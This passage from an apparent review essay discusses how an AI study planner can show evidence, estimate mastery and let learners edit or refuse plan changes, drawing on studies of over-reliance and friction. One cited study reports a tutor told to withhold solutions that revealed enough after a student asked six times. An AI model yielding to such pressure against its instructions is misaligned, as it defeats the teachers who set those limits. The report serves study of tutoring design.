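A newer experiment suggests that accuracy may be the wrong measure to compare. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether each set contained a particular theme. Some people had no AI, some received recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some could explore evidence but received no recommendation. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People with evidence alone were the slowest, taking 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for those with plain recommendations.

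The groups differed in how much evidence they needed before saying a theme was present. Recommendations lowered this threshold, and adding an explanation lowered it further. With evidence alone, the threshold was not significantly different from that of people with no AI. People who knew more about the task were better at spotting themes, but their thresholds did not depend on this knowledge. Benk and Miller conclude that recommendations introduce a hidden bias.

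That conclusion needs some care because the paper reports no direct test of evidence alone against a plain recommendation. Compared with having no AI, evidence alone lowered the threshold by 0.09 and a plain recommendation lowered it by 0.19. A lower threshold is also not always worse. People without AI were cautious about saying yes, and whether that caution was right depends on whether a wrong yes or a wrong no does more harm. The planner's decision about whether to speak up similarly depends on which mistake is more harmful. But a student should be able to set their own threshold, and a recommendation may shift it without their noticing.

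People read evidence when it is useful and easy to reach. *Show me the evidence* (2026) describes a fact-checking study in which people could open source documents beside each claim and the AI's verdict on it. The documents helped them judge the AI's output, whatever kind of explanation came with it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which appears to report the same study, found that 64% of the 208 participants opened both documents for every claim and only three opened none. Participants used the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong.

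That 64% is almost the same as the figure Kornowicz considered disappointing. The difference may lie in what people found when they clicked. A document about a claim helps people judge it. Kornowicz's charts showed how much each fact about a person raised or lowered the AI's estimate, which gives more information about the AI than about the person's income. Longer commentary from the AI doesn't necessarily help either. *From Text to Trust* (2025) added a language model's analysis to AI recommendations about income and reoffending, and found no significant change in accuracy or reliance. The planner should therefore show the student the test questions they got wrong, not just a bar labelled "recent performance".

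### Evidence can steer as surely as advice

A system that shows evidence without a recommendation can still influence what a student believes, because it chooses which evidence to show. In the earlier example, the two observations gave a 71% chance that the student had not mastered algebra. A student who reasons perfectly will arrive at 86% if the planner shows only the bad test, and at 29% if it shows only the homework problem. The planner can therefore change the student's estimate by 57 percentage points without giving any advice or showing anything false.

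Selective evidence can be harder to resist than a recommendation. A student who reads "move two hours to algebra" knows that the advice is meant to influence them. A list of test results looks like plain fact even when some results have been left out, and the student can't question results they have never seen.

The selection doesn't have to be deliberate. For one house in Le and colleagues' study, all the evidence favoured a medium price and there was strong evidence against a high one. Every participant who saw this evidence chose medium, but the actual price was high. In an example from *Could you be wrong* (2025), a chatbot's account of the "too much choice effect", the idea that having more options can make choosing harder, left out contrary research. When asked "could you be wrong?", the chatbot mentioned that some replications had failed to find a strong effect.

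Even a fair selection can influence people through its wording. Quan and Chin (2026), in *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty*, ran two experiments with 54 people each. Participants uncovered information about two options piece by piece and decided when to stop. An assistant summarised each participant's notes, either as a short gist or in detail. People who got the detailed version explored more before choosing. A planner that reduces a month of results to "algebra is slipping" may similarly discourage a student from looking further.

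A designer has to select which evidence to show, because a student won't read 200 exercise results. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues recommend including only the most relevant facts. But the planner can select by a rule that the student can see, such as showing the two strongest results on each side. It can also link to everything it left out and list what it doesn't have, such as essay marks the student has chosen not to share. A "What would make this wrong?" button would make it easy for the student to ask for the opposing evidence.

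### Letting people argue with the evidence

A student may also know something that changes what a piece of evidence means. The bad algebra test should count for less if the student had a headache, but a simple sum of weights cannot account for this. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes using formal argumentation, a branch of AI that represents a dispute as a network. Each piece of evidence and each hypothesis is an argument with a starting strength between 0 and 1. Links show which arguments support or attack others, and how strongly. The system then calculates a final strength for every argument and ranks the hypotheses.

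In the planner's network, "bad test" would support "has not mastered algebra", and "had a headache" would attack "bad test". When the student adds the headache, the hypothesis loses some support. The student could also change the strength of a link, or add an argument the planner had missed. Yin and colleagues want the method to follow certain rules. For example, new supporting evidence should never lower a hypothesis in the ranking, and people should be able to challenge any part of the network. They say several existing methods satisfy the first rule, but it is unclear whether small changes in the evidence could reverse a ranking.

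This is a position paper with no user study. The final strengths in its proposal are not probabilities, so nobody can check whether a strength of 0.40, which the joint top treatments receive in the paper's medical example, is well calibrated. Ranking the options also brings back much of what Miller wanted to remove. Miller warned in 2023 that giving a probability for each option could make people fixate on the most likely one. Yin and colleagues say their ranking only reflects the system's preferences and is not a final decision, but someone in a hurry will probably treat the top item as a recommendation.

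### What to put in front of the student

The right form depends partly on the planner's confidence. With a threshold of 0.33, the planner may bring up the two-hour switch at a probability of 0.4, but "Move two hours to algebra" would then sound far too confident. The planner should instead show the main results on each side and let the student choose between trying one of the three timetables and taking a short test first. At 0.9, it can reasonably recommend the switch, with the strongest evidence against it on the same screen.

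The choice also depends on what the student wants from the planner. Evidence takes longer to use, and *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) notes that people may prefer the ease of a simple recommendation. A tired student in the last week before the exam may have good reason to ask which timetable the planner recommends. The planner should answer plainly, since refusing would withhold information the student asked for. But the recommendation should not appear automatically every Sunday, or the student may stop looking at the results.

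When the student starts drafting their own timetable in the third week, the screen should show the evidence as they work. Gajos and Mamykina's second experiment suggests that people may learn very little when they decide first and see the advice afterwards. A student who plans with the algebra test and the latest essay marks in view has to work out what those results mean for the week ahead.

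## Building a change of plan that the learner can inspect, edit and refuse

Suppose the student looks at the evidence on algebra and decides to move the two hours. By then the planner has collected answers, estimated what the student knows, worked out what is going wrong and drafted a change. It still has to show the old and new plans together, get the student's decision, record it and let the student undo it. An early mistake affects every later step. If the planner counts a chatbot's answers as the student's own, for example, the student will be accepting or refusing the wrong proposal.

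### From answers to a mastery estimate

Many tutoring programs estimate mastery with Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson described in 1995. The method treats each skill, such as solving simultaneous equations, as either learned or not learned. The program can't observe which is true, so it keeps a probability and updates it after every answer. Four numbers control the updates. Noh and colleagues, who used this method in their simulation of how learners choose tasks, give the default values from TutorShop, a platform for tutoring programs:

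- Initial (0.25): the chance that a learner has the skill before starting
- Learning (0.22): the chance that a learner without the skill picks it up during one attempt
- Guess (0.2): the chance that a learner without the skill answers correctly anyway
- Slip (0.1): the chance that a learner with the skill gets the answer wrong

Say the student answers one question correctly. The program first works out how likely it is that the student already had the skill:

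(0.25 × 0.9) ÷ (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.2) = 0.60

It then allows for the chance that the student learned the skill during the attempt:

0.60 + 0.40 × 0.22 = 0.69

A second correct answer raises the estimate to 0.93, and a third raises it to 0.99, above the 0.95 that Noh and colleagues require for mastery.

If the first answer is wrong instead, the estimate drops to 0.04, and the learning step brings it back to 0.25. Further wrong answers leave it at 0.25, so with these defaults a student who has missed one question has the same estimate as a student who has missed ten. The planner should therefore keep each answer as well as the latest estimate.

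A chatbot can discuss algebra with the student, but it is poorly suited to estimating which skills the student has mastered. According to *Problems With Large Language Models for Learner Modelling* (2025), language models could not produce stable mastery probabilities across a set of skills from a learner's sequence of actions, even after further training. Newer models may do better, but anyone can rerun a separate formula on the same answers and get the same number, which helps when the student disputes the result.

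### When a chatbot may have supplied the answer

The guess rate of 0.2 assumes that a student who can't solve simultaneous equations will rarely get one right. With a chatbot within reach, this is no longer a safe assumption. Suppose three in four students who lack the skill paste the question into a chatbot that always answers correctly, and the rest guess as before. The chance of a correct answer without the skill is then 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.2, or 0.8. With that assumed figure, one correct answer supports a much lower estimate:

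(0.25 × 0.9) ÷ (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.8) = 0.27

0.27 + 0.73 × 0.22 = 0.43

| Correct answers in a row | Estimate with no AI help (guess rate 0.2) | Estimate with a chatbot within reach (guess rate 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.69 |

With the chatbot available, the student would need nine correct answers in a row for the estimate to pass 0.95. Even 0.43 is probably too high, because most of the rise comes from the 22% chance of learning from the attempt, and a student who copies an answer may learn nothing. Without the learning step, the estimate would be 0.27.

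*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) provides large-scale evidence of this problem. It analyses ten years of data from ALEKS, an adaptive maths program with more than four million students a year, and compares word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which a student has to work through on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent learning from word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. In a separate set of placement tests, students also sped up on word problems when unsupervised, but not when supervised.

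Rismanchian and colleagues then analyzed randomly assigned questions that tested what students remembered. Under supervision, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. If 60% of students would once have answered correctly, about 53% now would. Without supervision, the odds rose by 85%. A mastery estimate built from unsupervised answers could therefore have gone up while students were remembering less. The 25% figure is uncertain (the 95% interval runs from 2% to 44%), and the data don't show which students used a chatbot. But it is hard to think of an explanation other than chatbot use for odds that fell with supervision and rose without it.

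The planner has to record what help was available for each answer. Noh and colleagues used equation data with a crude version of this, in which any step with a hint counted as wrong. That rule keeps answers given with a hint from counting as mastery, but it treats a student who needed one hint like a student who had no idea. It also misses help from outside the program, such as a chatbot on the student's phone.

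*Agentic University* (Fan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a more careful record. Its system uses several AI agents to plan and teach a course around one learner's goal. The system records each piece of evidence with its source, conditions, time and quality rating, along with the claim it bears on and the updates it may trigger. A request for a hint can change how the system explains a topic, but only performance on an assessed task can change its estimate of what the learner can do, and only for the conditions of that task. One learner whom Fan and colleagues interviewed before building the system similarly said that a programming project that ran "does not say much", because AI had helped repair it.

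The kind of help the student had also matters. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with or without AI. Access to AI raised scores on unaided tests. The gains lasted for students who used the AI as a tutor but faded for those who had it write for them. A tick-box for "used AI" would not distinguish between these two groups.

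The planner can't detect help a student gets from a phone, so the student has to report it. A question such as "Did you do this alone, with a hint, or with a worked answer?" takes a second to answer, and a student has little reason to lie if the answer only affects their own timetable, but more reason if a teacher sees it. The planner can also set a few questions each week for the student to do without help, and give those more weight than the rest.

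### Arguing with the estimate

The system's estimate of what a learner knows may still be wrong, and the learner may know why. An open learner model lets the learner see that estimate. In a negotiated learner model, the learner can also challenge it, and the system can challenge the learner's own assessment of what they know.

An early example is Mr Collins, a program described in *Did i Say what i Think i Said* (Bull and Pain, 1995) that taught adults where to put pronouns in Portuguese sentences. For each rule, it stored the student's confidence in using the rule and its own rating of the student, based on their last five attempts. A student who thought the program's rating was too low could ask why and see those attempts. The student could then accept the rating, agree on a halfway point if the two ratings were close, or try a test sentence. A correct answer raised the program's rating.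 If the student and the program still disagreed, Mr Collins kept both ratings, and neither side could overrule the other.

Nine beginners tried the program. All of them looked at their learner model. Four challenged the program's rating, and the other five said they would if they disagreed strongly enough. Seven wanted the program to argue back when they tried to change its rating, partly because having to justify themselves would make them think. The other two did not want this, although both had started an argument with the program.

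Later systems settle disputes in different ways. EER-Tutor, which teaches database design, sets the student a question on the disputed topic and then settles the matter itself. In xOLM, the learner's view stands if the two sides can't agree, and EI-OSM refers the matter to a teacher. CALMsystem let children aged ten and eleven discuss their science knowledge with a chatbot. In a trial with 25 children, those who could talk to the chatbot became better at judging their own knowledge than those who could only look at the model.

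But learners are not always right about themselves. In a trial of another system, VisMod, children tended to raise their ratings rather than lower them. When researchers secretly planted errors in learner models, most learners could remove a misconception wrongly listed in their model, but none managed to correct a false entry about what they knew. Letting students type in a new mastery estimate would therefore make some estimates worse.

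Test questions are a fair way to settle a dispute about algebra, provided the student answers them without help. One question isn't enough, because a correct answer raises the planner's estimate from 0.25 to only 0.69. Three correct answers raise it to 0.99, while two correct answers followed by a wrong one raise it to 0.70. If the student does badly, the planner can keep its low estimate, but the student still decides how to use the two hours and can choose to keep the essay practice.

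### Drafting the smallest useful change

A low estimate doesn't show that the student needs more hours. In an interview with Fan and colleagues, one person listed reasons for not finishing work: gaps in knowledge, too little time, other priorities and unsuitable materials. If the student has spent the existing algebra hours on topics they already know, the planner should propose different exercises before it proposes taking time from essays.

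Agentic University gives this diagnosis to three separately prompted language models. One checks whether the evidence supports the judgement, another looks at how the learner works and how they ask for help, and the third examines results and errors. All three estimate how well the learner understands a concept, can apply it elsewhere and can work alone. If their estimates differ by more than a set amount, the models review one another's reasoning. The system then averages the estimates, giving more weight to those with higher reported confidence. This weighting could favour an overconfident model, and since all three read the same evidence, they may all make the same mistake.

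The diagnosis determines where the extra work goes. If the learner has misunderstood a concept, the system proposes a lesson before the topic that caused trouble. If the learner understands the concept but can't apply it or work alone, the system proposes practice after the topic. It doesn't change completed work or the rest of the sequence, and it can add only a limited amount around any one topic. When the gap is small, it records that no change is needed.

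*LearnMate²* (Wang, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) lets the learner start a change of plan. The system plans an online course, answers questions during study and sets a quiz at the end of each session. A learner who wants a different plan clicks "Generate Adjusted Plan", and the system proposes one based on the quiz results, the learner's questions and their stated preferences. The learner can accept, modify or reject it.

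This avoids unwanted proposals, but it depends on the learner noticing that the plan has stopped working. The study planner can offer the same button and still bring up algebra unprompted when the evidence passes its threshold for making a proposal. LearnMate² also feeds its recommendations back through the process that wrote the original plan, which could alter sessions that were working well. In an early trial, before the system had this feature, five people asked to adapt their plans over time and preferred small adjustments to a completely new plan.

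A small change to the student's plan might affect only two sessions. The planner should check the draft against fixed commitments before showing it, so that the student doesn't have to reject an impossible plan.

### Showing the old plan beside the new one

The student should be able to see exactly what they would gain and give up:

| Weekly session | Current plan | Proposed plan |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, one hour | Essay planning | Simultaneous equations |
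| Thursday, one hour | Timed essay | Quadratic equations |
| Other six hours | No change | No change |
| Total over six weeks | | 12 more hours of algebra, 12 fewer of essays |

Without such a comparison, learners can lose track of what they are agreeing to. One participant in Fan and colleagues' study, who used a different system called GenMentor, found it hard to tell which parts of a revised path were new and which had only moved. Another said it was easy to overlook the explanations on the page. The third row of the table is meant to prevent this confusion by telling the student that nothing else will change.

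The student should be able to edit each session in the right-hand column. They might keep Thursday's timed essay and change only Tuesday, which would move six hours over the six weeks. The planner should then make only that change. It can point out a problem, such as a topic that needs more than an hour a week, but it shouldn't quietly rearrange the other days.

Being unable to edit can put students off a tool they otherwise like. In *'I Spend All My Energy Preparing'*, Li, Esmaeiligoujar and colleagues (2026) gave six university students an hour each with SmartFlash, which makes flashcards from their study materials. The students badly wanted this help. One medical student had spent three months of a four-month revision period making cards and never got to review them all. But the students' most frequent complaint was that the version they tried didn't let them change or delete the cards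 it made. One said, "I wanted to edit, but it doesn't allow it. This makes me anxious."

Li and colleagues argue, without testing it, that editing is part of how students turn someone else's material into their own knowledge. This is plausible, especially for flashcards, where choosing the words may itself be good practice, but no group used an editable version and nobody measured what the students learned. The researchers had also asked GPT-5 beforehand to predict what users would need. It predicted that preparation took too long, but not that students would want to change the results, so designers probably shouldn't rely on a model to predict where learners want control.

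The student's acceptance should cover only the version on the screen. If the student accepts a draft on Friday and a homework result changes it on Saturday, the planner has to show the new draft instead of applying it automatically. The student should also have a "decide later" button that leaves the current plan running.

### After a "no"

A refusal should leave the timetable exactly as it was. It should also leave the mastery estimate alone, since turning down extra algebra is not evidence that the student can do algebra, or that they can't. The planner can then ask for a reason, with one tap to skip the question. Different reasons call for different changes:

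| The student's reason | What the planner records | When it can propose the switch again |
|---|---|---|
| "I had a headache during that test." | A dispute about the test, with the offer of a short unaided retest | After the retest, if the estimate is still low |
| "My essay coursework is due in two weeks." | A fixed commitment with an end date | After the deadline |
| "My degree needs a minimum essay mark." | A lasting requirement for every draft | When a draft leaves enough essay practice |
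| "I'd rather keep my essay hours." | A preference, in the student's words | When new evidence makes the case for algebra clearly stronger |
| No reason | The refusal only | At a later weekly review, if there is new evidence |

The second and third reasons are constraints, facts about the student's life that restrict which plans can work. Algebra practice would not reveal them. The planner should store them separately from its estimates of knowledge and check every later draft against them. It also needs to distinguish what the student can't do from what they would rather not do. A coursework deadline rules out some timetables, while a dislike of early mornings only makes some timetables less attractive.

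Agentic University sensibly gives what learners say about their goals and circumstances priority over what the system has inferred or assumed, and it records where each entry came from. Fan and colleagues' interviews show why the source matters. AI tools had discounted one learner's earlier scientific training because of their humanities background, and the mistake affected the study routes those tools suggested. If a student refused two Thursday sessions, the planner could make a similar mistake by inferring that the student is never free on Thursdays, so it would do better to ask.

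Constraints can also go out of date. A planner might keep reserving hours for an essay after the student has handed it in. Temporary constraints need an end date, and the student should be able to see all the constraints and delete any of them.

The planner may state a disagreement once. But if it repeats the same proposal every Sunday in slightly different words, the student might eventually accept just to make it stop. A fixed rule prevents that, such as requiring at least one new unaided test before the planner makes the proposal again.

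### Undoing a change and keeping the history

Since the student can't get back hours already spent, "undo" should restore the old division of hours from now on and keep a record of the work already done. Later changes may conflict with the old timetable, as when the student has moved a history session into the Thursday slot that the timed essay used to fill. The planner should show the restored timetable beside the current one and let the student choose, as it would with any other proposal.

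A useful history would include each version of the plan, who suggested the change, the evidence behind it, what the student edited and why they accepted or refused it. Agentic University stores much of this by linking each revision to its evidence, its diagnosis, the activities it changed or kept, and the old and new versions of the path. Three weeks later, the student could see that they had moved one hour instead of two because of a deadline, and check whether that reason still applied. They could also use the history to help judge their own planning.

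The history has to include the evidence too. Suppose the student answered one question correctly and the next one wrongly, giving an estimate of 0.39, but the second question's answer key turns out to have an error. Recalculating without that question gives 0.69. The planner can do this only if it has kept the individual answers in order, because each update starts from the one before. It should then withdraw any open proposal that relied on the lower figure. If the student has already accepted one, the planner should tell them that the reason for it has weakened and offer to restore the old plan.

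### Did learner control make the difference?

Wang et al. and Fan et al. both report better test results with their systems. The first of Wang et al.'s two studies, with 24 people, tested planning and study help separately, before the replanning feature existed. Half the participants took quizzes, and their scores with LearnMate² did not differ significantly from those with an online course and Google's Gemini.

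In the second study, 16 people tried both the complete LearnMate² system and Khan Academy with Gemini. Their average scores were higher with LearnMate² on both quizzes (13.4 vs. 10.9 out of 15, and 7.9 vs. 5.9 out of 10). But they took each quiz straight after studying, before they adjusted their plans, so accepting, modifying or rejecting a proposal can't explain the higher scores. The planning and study help is a more likely explanation.

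Participants valued having control. Five said they preferred to share the planning with the system rather than leave it all to AI, and one liked being able to treat a plan as "a rough outline". The same person said that letting the system adjust things was easier when they were "feeling lazy". The session lasted about an hour and a half, too short to show which attitude would prevail over six weeks.

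Fan and colleagues compared Agentic University with GenMentor over about 54 hours, with 16 learners using each. Scores on a 50-point test rose by an average of 12.19 points with Agentic University and 5.61 with GenMentor, a statistically significant difference. The Agentic University group started about three points lower and finished about four points higher, so part of its larger gain may be catching up.

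The two systems also differed in many other ways. Agentic University had videos, written projects and a simulated workplace task, while GenMentor used text and quizzes. Any of these differences could have raised scores, and so could extra study time, which the comparison did not take into account. Learner authority is one of the less likely explanations, because both systems let learners decide. Agentic University asked for confirmation before changing the path, and GenMentor's learners clicked a button to request a new one. Only 13 people using Agentic University and seven using GenMentor reported a revision. Learners rated their sense of agency and engagement higher with Agentic University (77 compared with 63 out of 100), but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

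To find out what the authority to refuse adds, researchers would need to give two groups the same planner and proposals, and let only one group refuse them. They would also need to count the refusals. Neither paper reports how many proposals learners turned down, and Fan and colleagues leave the study of rejected changes to future work. If learners refused few proposals, a system that made the same changes without asking might have produced similar scores.

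## Trust, over-reliance and how to make learners weigh a proposal

The student can edit, refuse or undo whatever the planner proposes, but these options do little good if the student taps "accept" without reading. Researchers have tried many ways to make people think before they accept advice from AI. Several reduce over-reliance, but they also take time, try people's patience and give the system some influence over how the learner thinks.

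### Why a right to refuse goes unused

Checking advice takes effort and often turns out to have been unnecessary. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) argues that people weigh this effort against what they stand to gain. For example, they rarely send a suggested automatic reply to an important email from their boss. This is also why explanations often fail to reduce over-reliance. An explanation doesn't make checking easier if working through it is as hard as doing the task alone. To check the algebra proposal, the student has to open the test, remember how it went and think about their essays, whereas accepting takes one tap.

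People also tend to stick with the default. In *Making AI-Generated Feedback Matter* (Alsaiari, Lodge and colleagues, 2026), university students wrote practice questions and other study material for their classmates. In one semester they could open an AI assistant while drafting, but they did so for only 1% of drafts, because the default was to work without it. If a planner's changes took effect unless the student objected, the same inertia would lead students to accept them.

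A fluent system can also appear more reliable than it is. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, had 27 people solve visual puzzles alone, then showed them an AI's answer, and then its explanation. Accuracy rose from 37% to 50% after the answer and was 49% after the explanation. Confidence hardly changed after the answer but rose after the explanation, even though accuracy did not. People who check an AI's claims may also do it badly. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of searching for information with chatbots, 87% of participants used a fact-checking tool at least once, but some "checked" a chatbot's claim by asking the same chatbot. The study also suggests that a warm tone nudges people to trust a chatbot when they are unsure.

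### Trust that tracks accuracy

Suppose the planner makes ten proposals and seven are good. One student accepts those seven and refuses the rest. Another also accepts seven, but chooses based on how tired they are, so on average they accept about five good proposals and two bad ones. Both students accept equally often, but only the first student's choices depend on whether the proposal is good. To choose this way, a student needs information that differs between good and bad proposals, such as whether the planner had recent unaided test results. A "70% accurate" label doesn't help, because it applies equally to all ten.

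Trust that doesn't match an AI's accuracy can do harm without any benefit. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an experiment in which 199 people looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI made suggestions, but for a quarter of the meals it picked the wrong ingredient to replace. People who trusted the AI more were more likely to repeat its mistakes, but they were not significantly more likely to follow it when it was right.

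### Answering first, waiting or asking for help

Doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt snap judgements. Buçinca and colleagues adapted this idea and tested three ways to interrupt people's quick acceptance of an AI's suggestion. One design made people choose before they saw the suggestion, and then let them change their minds. Another made them wait 30 seconds while the screen showed a message that the AI was processing the image. The third showed the suggestion only if people clicked a button. For comparison, two designs showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately, one of them with a note whenever the AI's confidence was low.

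The table shows how people did at picking the ingredient to remove:

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The three kinds of friction did not differ significantly. Together they undid a little under half of the damage from bad suggestions, and people with no AI still did much better on those meals. Overall accuracy barely changed, which implies that friction also made people slightly less accurate when the AI was right (about 67% correct compared with 72%). A designer should therefore add friction where the advice is often wrong, or where accepting bad advice does more harm than rejecting good advice.

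People found the designs with friction more complex, and they tended to like a design less when it protected them better from over-reliance. Buçinca and colleagues also warn that friction mainly helps people who enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, those people's accuracy on the whole task, which included choosing a replacement ingredient, rose from 2% to 11%, while everyone else's rose from 3% to 6%. But both groups improved about equally at spotting which ingredient to remove, so the evidence that friction helps one group more is mixed.

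Adding friction when a learner makes a decision may not be enough, since Gajos and Mamykina found that choosing first did not help people learn more. The 30-second wait was also artificial, because the AI was simulated and had nothing to process. A student who found out that their planner used such delays would have good reason to trust it less.

### Shorter answers and visible doubt

A chatbot's design can also make its mistakes easier to notice. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, tested two changes to a chatbot for science and technology subjects. Shorter replies helped learners detect faulty logic, perhaps because they had less text to search, but did not lead them to consult other sources. When the chatbot always expressed uncertainty, learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were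 mixed.

Constant doubt, like the "70% accurate" label, can make a learner more suspicious of every answer, including the correct ones, but it can't show them which answer to suspect. The planner should express doubt only when it has a reason, and it should give that reason, for example, "This is based on three results, two of them from the same afternoon."

### Taking a position before the AI replies

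Some teachers want students to commit to a position before an AI says anything. Zahra, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fluency Without Evidence*, tried this for a semester in two graduate research methods courses, with 20 student participants. Students had to state and justify a position, and the AI was then supposed to reply only with questions. Unlike the people judging meals, they never got to compare their answer with the AI's.

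Students rated their understanding of AI higher at the end of the semester. Their ratings of their critical thinking and metacognition did not change reliably, and neither did their scores on three factual questions. The lack of reliable change is weak evidence against the method, since only 11 students answered the factual questions and all of them had already got one of the three right at the start. There was no comparison group, so students' ratings of their understanding of AI could have risen over the semester without the method.

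In the transcripts, students ignored the AI's questions about a quarter of the time, often pasting in their instructor's next question instead. One complained that the questions were "never ending". But another wrote that a question was "making me uncomfortable in a useful way", and then recognised that they had been looking for excuses for a result that didn't fit their theory. Requiring students to state a position can prompt that kind of thinking, but they can also type something just to get past the requirement.

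### Turning feedback into steps

Alsaiari and colleagues compared three ways of offering AI help to 13,037 students across 70 course offerings. In the first semester, students could read AI comments on their drafts. In the second, they got no comments but could open an AI assistant, which almost nobody used. In the third, they received comments, were prompted to pick the suggestions worth pursuing, and could then discuss those with the AI before revising. These steps were optional, and students selected no suggestions for 37% of drafts.

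| | Comments only | Optional assistant | Comments, selection and discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of revising after AI help | 14.1% | 0.1% | 26.2% |
| Classmates' rating of the work (out of 5) | 4.19 | 4.24 | 4.33 |

The structured steps probably led to more revision, but it is hard to tell how much more. Different students took part each semester, and the third semester used a newer AI model. The study also counted only immediate edits in the first semester but any later edit in the third, which favours the structured version. The ratings are even harder to interpret, because students who almost never used the AI got slightly better ratings than those who received its comments, so ratings evidently varied between semesters for other reasons.

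The study also recorded only whether students edited their work after getting AI help, not whether they turned down bad suggestions, so more revision may not mean better judgement. The selection step is still worth copying, because a student who has to pick the useful parts of a proposal can't accept all of it with one tap.

### Asking what a plan assumes

The experiment closest to the study planner concerns plans that an AI writes before it carries out a task. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people writing tasks in which the AI produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, one group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, a second considered what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a control group did neither.

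Asking about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without making the task more mentally demanding. Combining this with what-if questions seemed to add nothing and may have done harm. People still thought the what-if questions were more helpful, so a designer who relied on a satisfaction survey would have chosen the less effective exercise.

### The best remedy depends on the task

Cohen and colleagues also compared different kinds of support on two tasks, with 20 people in each group. The AI was right on six questions out of ten. On visual puzzles, people got 25% right alone and between 54% and 61% with the AI's answer. Adding an explanation, a heatmap or the AI's probabilities made no significant difference.

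On logic questions from the American law school admission test, the AI's written explanations helped a great deal:

| Support on the logic questions | Correct overall | Corrected the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 48.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and AI explanation | 72.5% | 47.5% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 55.5% | 36.2% |
| Answer and probabilities | 47.0% | 35.0% |

One likely reason is that a reader can compare a verbal argument with the question line by line, while a description of a visual pattern is harder to check. That would fit the idea that explanations work when they make checking easier. But the two tasks used different AI models, so the explanations of the logic questions may have been better. Even with those explanations, people left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

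A student can check the claim "You left out the minus sign in questions 3, 5 and 8" against the test paper in a minute, but can't check "71% likely". A proposal based mainly on that number therefore needs some other safeguard.

### What students do with a tutor that holds back answers

Students also find ways around designs meant to make them think. *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (Tompkins, Wasinger and colleagues, 2026) followed 309 students through a semester-long cybersecurity course. Students solved practical challenges, such as breaking into a deliberately vulnerable website, and could ask an AI tutor for help. The tutor was instructed to guide them with questions and had no access to the solutions.

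The study divided 25,261 conversations into three types. Just over half were short, with at most three student messages, often to fix one bug or confirm an approach. The longer ones were split almost evenly between "reactive" and "proactive". In reactive conversations, students tended to start with general confusion, then paste in code and error messages for the tutor to interpret. In proactive ones, students asked specific questions and used the answers to build their own solution.

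Students asked for the full solution in 25.8% of reactive conversations and 11.8% of proactive ones. They asked more than once in 10.9% and 1.8% respectively. The same student could have both kinds of conversation. One student asked for the solution six times during a cryptography challenge, until the tutor had revealed enough to solve it.

Students completed the challenge in 90.7% of proactive conversations and 87.5% of reactive ones, and the gap grew from under one percentage point in the first module to 14.3 points in the last. But the difference within each module could have been due to chance, and stronger students may simply ask better questions. Students with a larger share of proactive conversations also trusted the tutor's information less. Perhaps their precise questions exposed more of its mistakes, in which case their lower trust may have matched its accuracy better.

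Students resist guidance from other tutors too. Neagu, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors*, examined 9,490 chats and found that students in real courses took up a tutor's step-by-step guidance much less than is assumed in standard tests of tutors. They argue that this isn't always bad for learning, because a student may have a different goal from the tutor's. For example, someone revising the night before an exam may already understand the method and only want to check an answer.

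### When a prompt to reflect takes control away

This leads to a serious objection to all forms of friction. Authority over a decision includes authority over what to consider and how long to think. A system that forces a pause takes some of that authority from the student, and it does so on poor evidence, because it has no record of the thinking the student did elsewhere, such as on the bus. A student who gets a reminder every time may also never learn to notice alone when a decision deserves more thought. Finally, the standard of good thinking built into the system may be wrong. In their paper on the design workshop with 18 students, Fan and colleagues ask "who regulates the regulator?" Adding another system to check the first would only move the problem to the second.

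The second AI in that workshop was ChatWise, a browser extension that comments on the prompts a student sends to ChatGPT. The students first did a writing or programming task without it and then used it. Some appreciated it, and one said it helped them "snap out of autopilot mode". Fan and colleagues identified four tensions in what they experienced:

- Assistance and reflection: a student who had finished a program and wanted help with a small formatting error got a red warning about asking for direct help. Another followed ChatWise's advice to break a problem into steps, and ChatWise then criticised the steps as too direct.
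- Immediate intervention and space to think: advice that came after ChatGPT's answer was easy to ignore, but students also wanted room to develop their ideas over several messages.
- Visibility and attention: comments vanished before some students had read them, and covered the text that others were reading.
- Adaptation and control: students wanted advice suited to their experience, but also wanted to decide how it adapted.

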